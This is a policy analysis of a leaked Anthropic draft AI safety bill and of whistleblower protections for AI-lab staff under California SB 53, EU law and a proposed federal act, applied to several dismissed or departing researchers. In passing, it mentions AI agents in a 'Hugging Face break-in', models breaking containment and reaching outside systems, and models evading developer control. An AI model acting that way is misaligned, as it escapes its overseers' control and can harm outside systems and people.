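Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing more than other leading developers had. He thought it improved on FRONTIER in places. For example, auditors would work with a developer continuously and have better access to its information, although he thought the access clause still raised constitutional problems about searches.

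He agreed that the draft was weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but saw a possible reason. A president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse those two powers, so someone who took safety seriously might want to limit them.

Although Bullock used the words "pretty reasonable", he was not defending the bill as it stood. He wrote that new proposals should go further than FRONTIER because political support for safety had grown since July. After reading Calvin's comments, he added that it was "kind of wild" for the draft not to require evaluators to have a government licence. He expected unlicensed evaluators to compete for developers' business by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

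### How one clause lost its limits

*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, reported that the government could block the release of a model found to pose an imminent risk of "killing or injuring more than 50 people" or of doing over $1 billion in damage. This is mostly right but leaves out two limits on the blocking power.

The article omits the word "seriously". The draft's threshold is death or serious injury, so a risk of cuts and bruises to 51 people would not meet it. The article also never mentions that Commerce has to persuade a court, and it quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that the proposal gives the federal government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". A reader would reasonably conclude that officials could stop a model on their own.

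Both omissions make Anthropic's proposal look tougher than it was. The second is more serious because the need for a court order was central to the dispute. The omissions need not have been deliberate, since a short news story has to leave something out and the company's own description had also left out the judge.

Critics also simplified the text, but in the other direction. Calvin described the threshold as killing more than 50 people, without mentioning serious injuries. Mowshowitz wrote that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in "would not trigger anything" because it fell below the threshold. He was probably right that the break-in would not have been enough to block a model. But Anthropic said the draft required developers to report any case in which a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which describes that incident well.

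### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what its June ideas would look like as a bill. The draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. Some ideas, such as Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing the industry down, were so new that the company did not yet know how to turn them into legislation.

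Mowshowitz replied that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is what the company is asking for. This is a strong objection to the claim that the draft was only partial. Congress usually weakens a proposal as it negotiates, so a company that wants strict rules has little reason to begin with mild ones. But Cimino pointed out that some members of Congress would not support any safety bill that left the states free to regulate. Anthropic may have been trying to write something they could accept.

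Cimino argued that the power to block a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products in February, and in June the government used export controls to force the company to suspend its two most advanced models. Anthropic cut off access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

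The fear of abuse is a good reason to involve a judge, but a weaker reason to make the developer's losses a factor in the decision. It does not justify letting evaluators certify themselves, and it does not explain why state courts, which the president does not control, should lose their power to suspend a model. Cimino said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place, so it would not even have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June.

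Cimino also compared the court order with how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz thought those dangers were too ordinary for the comparison, because a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down before defending the decision in court, which is roughly how FRONTIER would work.

Anthropic's critics usually accuse it of wanting rules so strict that only large companies can follow them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected the June proposals to revive that charge. In October, most complaints were that the company wanted rules too weak to restrain it. Both accusations assume that Anthropic was protecting its business, so pointing out that it had a business interest can't settle either one.

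### What Anthropic agreed to change

Anthropic clearly promised to revise only one part of the draft, the wording on preemption. Cimino said this wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate "a lab's capacity to shut down a model".

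A state that regulates a lab's capacity to shut down a model can require the lab to have an off switch, but it can't necessarily order the lab to use it. This is probably why the promised changes did not satisfy the podcast host Rob Wiblin.

Anthropic was less definite about the rest:

- **Blocking a model.** Cimino said the bar "can’t be so high that the power never gets used", but offered only to keep discussing it.
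- **The threshold.** He said it was probably time to re-evaluate the figures, without proposing new ones.
- **Evaluators.** He promised proposals "soon" on what to require of them, and said Anthropic was still thinking about how to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one.
- **Incident reports.** The company was looking into stricter requirements.

Publication of the draft almost certainly led Anthropic to promise to rewrite the preemption clause. The company had been showing lawmakers the existing text, and it announced the change within four days of the leak. Without publication, congressional staff might have asked for the same change in private, but the public would not have known about it or been able to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz said he had rushed out his first post partly so that Anthropic's employees could ask questions, but there is no public record of whether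 they did.

### Whether it matters who leaked it

Nobody has said publicly who gave Politico the draft or why, so calling the source a whistleblower would be a guess. The source could have been a congressional aide who wanted to stop the bill, a rival company that wanted to embarrass Anthropic, or an employee who wanted the bill strengthened.

The source hardly matters for establishing what the draft contained, because Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the bill and defended particular clauses, and its critics could quote the text. In the Q* story of 2023, by contrast, readers could not see the letter and had to trust two anonymous people.

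The leaker's identity matters more for judging what the draft omits than what it contains. Cimino said that "a version" had reached the press, so there may have been others. Anthropic may also have told some offices that it would accept stronger terms, and a leaker who wanted to damage the company would have had no reason to disclose that. Anthropic declined to tell Bloomberg how widely it had pitched the bill or how lawmakers had responded. The draft is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to propose in private, but much weaker evidence of what it would have accepted.

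The timing may also have been deliberate. Congress was away until after the November elections, and Mowshowitz feared that Republicans would use the weeks before the new Congress met to pass preemption in exchange for modest safety rules. The mid-October leak gave opponents time to organise, though it would have done so even if the source had just been careless.

### What has happened since

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft by early December. On 5 November the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Another was a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. In September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) had cited sources who said the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before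 2027.

Democrats, who had mostly resisted preemption, then won both chambers in the elections, which changed what a safety bill would need to offer. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

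Trahan's outline goes much further towards the critics' position on state law than anything Anthropic has promised. The election is a more likely cause than the leak, because her party no longer needs to give up state laws to win Republican votes in the House. Meanwhile, California has continued to plan for a role that Anthropic's draft might have restricted. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations the day before Trahan released her outline, including ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies.

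## What the law and company policies protect

Anthropic's draft bill would have left state whistleblower laws in place. California's laws matter most because most leading American developers have their headquarters there. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an explainer from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that no general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but not yet for AI.

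### The parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to define who can use it, what they can report and who can receive the report. A law for employees may leave out contractors and the staff of outside evaluators. One that covers only breaches of law doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that is legal. A person may lose protection by taking even an accurate report to the wrong recipient.

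Most whistleblower laws require that the person reasonably believed what they reported, so someone who made an honest mistake can still be protected. An employee who suffers retaliation may be reinstated or receive lost pay or other compensation. The burden of proof often decides the case, because employers rarely record that they dismissed someone for complaining. Under many laws, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

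California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a law or regulation, either to a government agency or to someone inside the company who can deal with the problem. AI companies' staff had this protection before there were laws about frontier models, but it does not protect those who report dangers that break no law.

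### California's SB 53

In January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) extended protection to reports about some dangers that don't break the law. It protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not include an engineer who trains them. Changes to the bill removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis.

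A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The threshold is the one Anthropic copied into its draft: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
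- With no meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An employee who thought a chatbot was harming teenagers one at a time could not rely on this part of the law.

Covered employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself. This is useful because a large developer that skips a test required by its own safety framework may now be breaking the law.

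Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, explain that the older section 1102.5 protects any California employee who reports a breach of SB 53, whatever their job. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) overlook this in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. A company can still narrow the protection by promising less in its framework.

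Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Reporters and private evaluators are not on the list. Developers may not use a rule, policy or contract to prevent such reports. LawAI had warned that an earlier draft, which did not mention contracts, might have missed individual non-disclosure agreements. The final law does mention contracts.

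Under SB 53, an employee who sues must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief while the case continues must consider the chilling effect on other employees. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but the law does not provide for extra back pay, and its fines do not apply to retaliation.

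Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports the office has reviewed. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

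### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, was set to apply the directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026.

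The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. Koivula and Koch's guide to the two European laws, which was written before that date, lists contractors, suppliers, trainees, job applicants and former workers, as well as people who help someone make a report. But to be covered, a person must either work in the EU or have an EU contract. An employee in Dublin with a Californian contract could therefore use the directive, but a colleague in San Francisco with the same contract could not. Google DeepMind's staff in London would normally have to rely on British law.

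People can report only breaches of EU law or attempts to get around it, but the AI Act's duties are broad enough to make many dangerous practices illegal. Koivula and Koch give the example of a developer that doesn't protect a high-risk model well enough against cyberattacks. They were unsure whether the rules covered dangers from a model that a company used only internally. If the rules don't, that would be a serious gap, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

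A worker can report to the company's own channel, a public authority, or both. The directive also protects people who go to the press if they have already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. Under Article 15, an unanswered internal report is not enough, although Koivula and Koch's summary implies that it is. People can go straight to the press and still be protected if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to get the breach dealt with.

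The AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models, has an online reporting tool. The office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Staff can also use the tool to ask further questions of people who report anonymously, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The tool opened before the AI Act's protection against retaliation applied, so its first users depended mainly on confidentiality. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest legal protection to come from reporting through national authorities.

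If an employer punishes someone after a protected report, the employer has to prove that it had good reasons unrelated to the report. Other protections depend partly on national law. A 2024 review by the European Commission found that several countries still needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report three things:

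- a security weakness that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI
- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security

The third of these sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover many dangers that SB 53 leaves out.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want to remove the bill's words about an appropriate response. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could cite almost any response in its defence. This is a little too pessimistic, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief on both points. But the first person to warn a manager about a new danger could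 still be unprotected, because the company would not yet have had a chance to respond.

The bill would protect reports to supervisors, colleagues who can deal with the problem, regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress, but it does not mention the press. Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. The burden of proof is much the same as under SB 53. A successful complainant would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or require private arbitration first.

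The bill's time limits should be reviewed before it becomes law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports a six-year limit, but that limit applies to lawsuits, not to complaints to the Department of Labor. Those complaints would follow the procedures of an aviation safety law that normally allows only 90 days. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss the deadline for filing a complaint.

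*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had endorsed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible. The bill was still with that committee in June 2026, with no recorded action, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

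In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, which did not name anyone who had objected. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although Grassley could introduce it again.

### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

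Protection from dismissal is of limited use if the company can sue over the disclosure. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI).

The immunity therefore does not cover disclosures to reporters or private evaluators. It also does not clearly apply when someone reveals a secret to warn officials about a danger that is legal. It does not prevent the employer from firing the person, which is a matter for whistleblower law.

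This could weaken Grassley's bill, which protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A researcher might give a regulator the secret design of a model because she thinks nobody will be able to monitor it. If no law forbids the design, the company could argue that she disclosed a trade secret unlawfully and so has no protection. She could reply that the bill treats a failure to respond to such a danger as a violation. Adding a sentence to the bill that extends the immunity to disclosures about dangers would resolve this.

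The European rule is clearer. According to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 21 Measures for protection against retaliation*, someone who makes a protected report is not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

### Who could hear about a legal danger

Suppose a researcher learns that her employer is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and kill thousands of people. The release would not break any law or any promise in the company's safety framework. For the European column, suppose she has an EU contract.

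| She tells | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if her job includes managing such risks | No, because there is no breach of EU law | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company has failed to respond properly |
| A regulator | Yes, on the same condition, if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | No, for the same reason | Yes, on the same condition |
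| A third-party evaluator | No | No | Probably not |
| A reporter | No | No | No |

Small changes to the facts alter the answers. If the model could help only with ordinary explosives, SB 53 would no longer protect her. If the release did breach the AI Act, which is quite likely for a model this dangerous, the directive would protect her when she reported it to her manager and the regulator. It would also protect her if she told a reporter, provided she met the conditions for going public.

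The federal bill probably doesn't protect reports to evaluators, because it covers reports to people "working for the employer" who can investigate. An auditor hired by the developer might count as working for the employer, but METR would have a weaker case because it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. Under SB 53, a government body that tests models might count as a federal authority.

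An employee needs no special protection for telling an evaluator something the company has authorised, but may need it when there is a dispute over what the company authorised, as there is between Balesni and OpenAI. The evaluator may be best able to judge a technical warning, but the employee is legally safer sending it to the attorney general.

### Kokotajlo, Coxon and the dismissed researchers

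When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act was in force, and Grassley had not introduced his bill. California's general whistleblower law already applied, but it protected reports of lawbreaking. Kokotajlo's main public warning was about dangers that mostly broke no law. His one specific complaint, about the GPT-4 test in India, concerned a voluntary review board.

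The newer laws would not have changed much for him. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but it does not give anyone a general right to criticise a company in the press. It also does not mention former employees, and it is unclear whether his work on forecasting and governance would have made him a covered employee. Grassley's bill would cover him as a former employee if he went to Congress or a regulator, but not if he went to the *New York Times*.

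SB 53 was in force when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He announced his resignation on X and then spoke to reporters, and the law protects neither. He worked on pretraining, so he may not have been a covered employee, and it is not publicly known whether he had raised a formal concern inside the company. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he was not reporting a breach. He has not accused Anthropic of retaliating, and he lost his unvested equity because he chose to leave, so there is nothing for a whistleblower law to remedy.

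Coxon gave evidence to New York's city council. California's general law protects an employee who testifies to a public body about a suspected breach of law. Grassley's bill protects testimony in investigations by Congress, regulators and law enforcement, but does not mention city councils.

SB 53 matters most for Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. As safety researchers, they have a better claim than Coxon to be covered employees, although that depends on their actual duties. SB 53 could protect the internal warnings that Korbak and Balesni say they gave, if the two men reasonably believed that the danger was specific and catastrophic or that OpenAI was breaking its own framework. It would not protect their contacts with outside groups.

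If either man could show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. It would presumably rely on the leak investigation and its rules on outside contacts. The missing Signal messages would leave it with less evidence of a breach, but a judge could accept that deleting messages was itself a good reason for dismissal.

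Wang's position is harder to assess. It is not publicly known whether she made an internal report that the law would protect, or whether the people who dismissed her knew of one. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her, her access to an executive's email, also has less to do with safety work.

California's general law also presumes retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, according to Gitau and colleagues, though the employer can rebut this. The rule could help Balesni, whose August proposal falls within that period. But he would need to have reported a suspected breach of law, and proposing that the industry avoid a type of design may not be enough.

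Grassley's bill would give the three researchers stronger remedies, but not for reports to METR. The researchers have not published a legal complaint that would show which of these arguments they plan to use.

### What the companies promise

Developers can offer more protection than the law requires. OpenAI has an integrity hotline and a policy on raising concerns, though neither is the "verifiably anonymous" process requested in the open letter of June 2024. If only five people knew about a problem, the company may easily work out who reported it, even if the hotline withholds the person's name.

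Anthropic promised a more specialised route in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety rulebook. Staff would be able to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, who would understand the rules, or to the board if the report concerned that executive. The process was still internal, and it didn't cover safety concerns outside the policy.

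OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories agree to maintain channels for concerns and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if those people reasonably believe the information is accurate. This promise goes further than the directive by covering risks as well as breaches. It is doubtful whether an employee in California could enforce it. Meta did not sign the code, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

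| | What SB 53 requires of large developers | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | An internal process for covered employees | Access for other staff, contractors and evaluators |
| Anonymity | Covered employees can report without giving a name | Proof that the company cannot identify them |
| Independence | Directors see reports every quarter, except a director whom the report accuses | Whether the legal department runs the investigation |
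| Outcomes | Monthly updates to the person who reported | Any publication of numbers or results |

A legal department's job is to protect the company. The same lawyers could investigate a safety report and advise on dismissing the person who made it. A company could avoid this conflict by sending reports to a board committee with its own outside lawyer.

Outsiders can compare these promises much more easily than their results. Each developer could publish how many reports it received, how long they took to resolve and how many led to a change. It would need to count safety reports separately, because personnel complaints made up most of the hotline reports that Stubben and Welch studied.

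### Arguments over broader protection

The main argument for a broader law is still that many of the dangers insiders notice are legal, as the 2024 letter said. Grassley's bill takes its "substantial and specific danger" standard from the law that has protected federal employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues write that New York is the only state that protects more than reports of legal violations, but LawAI describes an Illinois law that protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith. A broader law would therefore extend a familiar rule to a new group of workers.

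Employers may worry that an employee who expects to lose his job for poor work could send his manager a safety warning and then call the dismissal retaliation. Requiring a reasonable belief stops the most obvious abuses, and an employer with good records can prove its reasons. But the employer has to prove them by clear and convincing evidence, which is a high standard. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include a 90-day presumption of retaliation like California's, which would give such an employee another advantage. The case for this presumption is strongest when the employee made the report before learning of any disciplinary problem.

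LawAI takes the risk to trade secrets seriously. If a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could legally obtain a rival's methods by hiring one of its engineers. A public warning could also help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. LawAI suggests protecting only reports to a secure government office. This deals with most of the problem, but for the reports to be useful, the office must have staff who can understand them and be willing to act on them.

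Opponents can also argue that a federal law would duplicate existing ones. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. That helps some people at Google or Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when the people in these cases left. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous would also have to present the concern as securities fraud. The criticism is fairer where Grassley's bill covers breaches of federal law, which Californians can already report under state law.

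Gitau and colleagues argue that the bill should go further, and several of their proposals address pressures that are unusually strong in AI:

- Evaluators' staff would gain protection, since they may see a developer's secret test results without working for it.
- Employers could not use a worker's visa as a means of retaliation.
- Compensation would explicitly include equity, which self-reported data put at 44 to 57% of Anthropic engineers' pay.
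- Companies that retaliate could face fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

The equity proposal could matter more than the bill's double back pay. If half of someone's pay is equity and a court counts only salary, doubling the award only gives the person what they would have earned. The proposed fine is harder to judge. A large company would take it seriously, but the maximum would apply to each violation, so the fines from a dispute with one employee could far exceed the harm to that person.

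They also want to protect people who go public after other channels have failed, or when a danger is imminent. This resembles the European rule. They call it unprecedented in the United States, which is true for most private workers, but federal law can protect government employees who speak to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. For AI companies, the proposal would have to address who decides that the other channels have failed, which the 2024 letter left open. A court could decide afterwards, but employees would have to go public before knowing whether they were protected.

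Gitau and colleagues wrote for two organisations, including AIWI, which advises whistleblowers. They therefore say much less about employers' costs than about gaps in protection.

Dyck and colleagues found no effect from the protection Congress created after Enron, which is the most uncomfortable evidence for supporters of such laws. The way officials applied the law may be part of the reason. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company, according to a 2010 statement from Grassley's office that Gitau and colleagues cite. Congress later corrected that, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended the law to contractors' employees. If narrow definitions were the problem, SB 53 could repeat it, because it covers only employees with responsibility for risk.

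Rewards had a clearer effect in the same fraud research, but none of the three regimes pays people for reporting. Grassley's bill would compensate people for retaliation, not for the report itself. The False Claims Act might provide a reward if a developer had defrauded the government, for example by lying about a product it sold to the Pentagon. It would not reward a researcher for reporting a dangerous model that the developer had described honestly.
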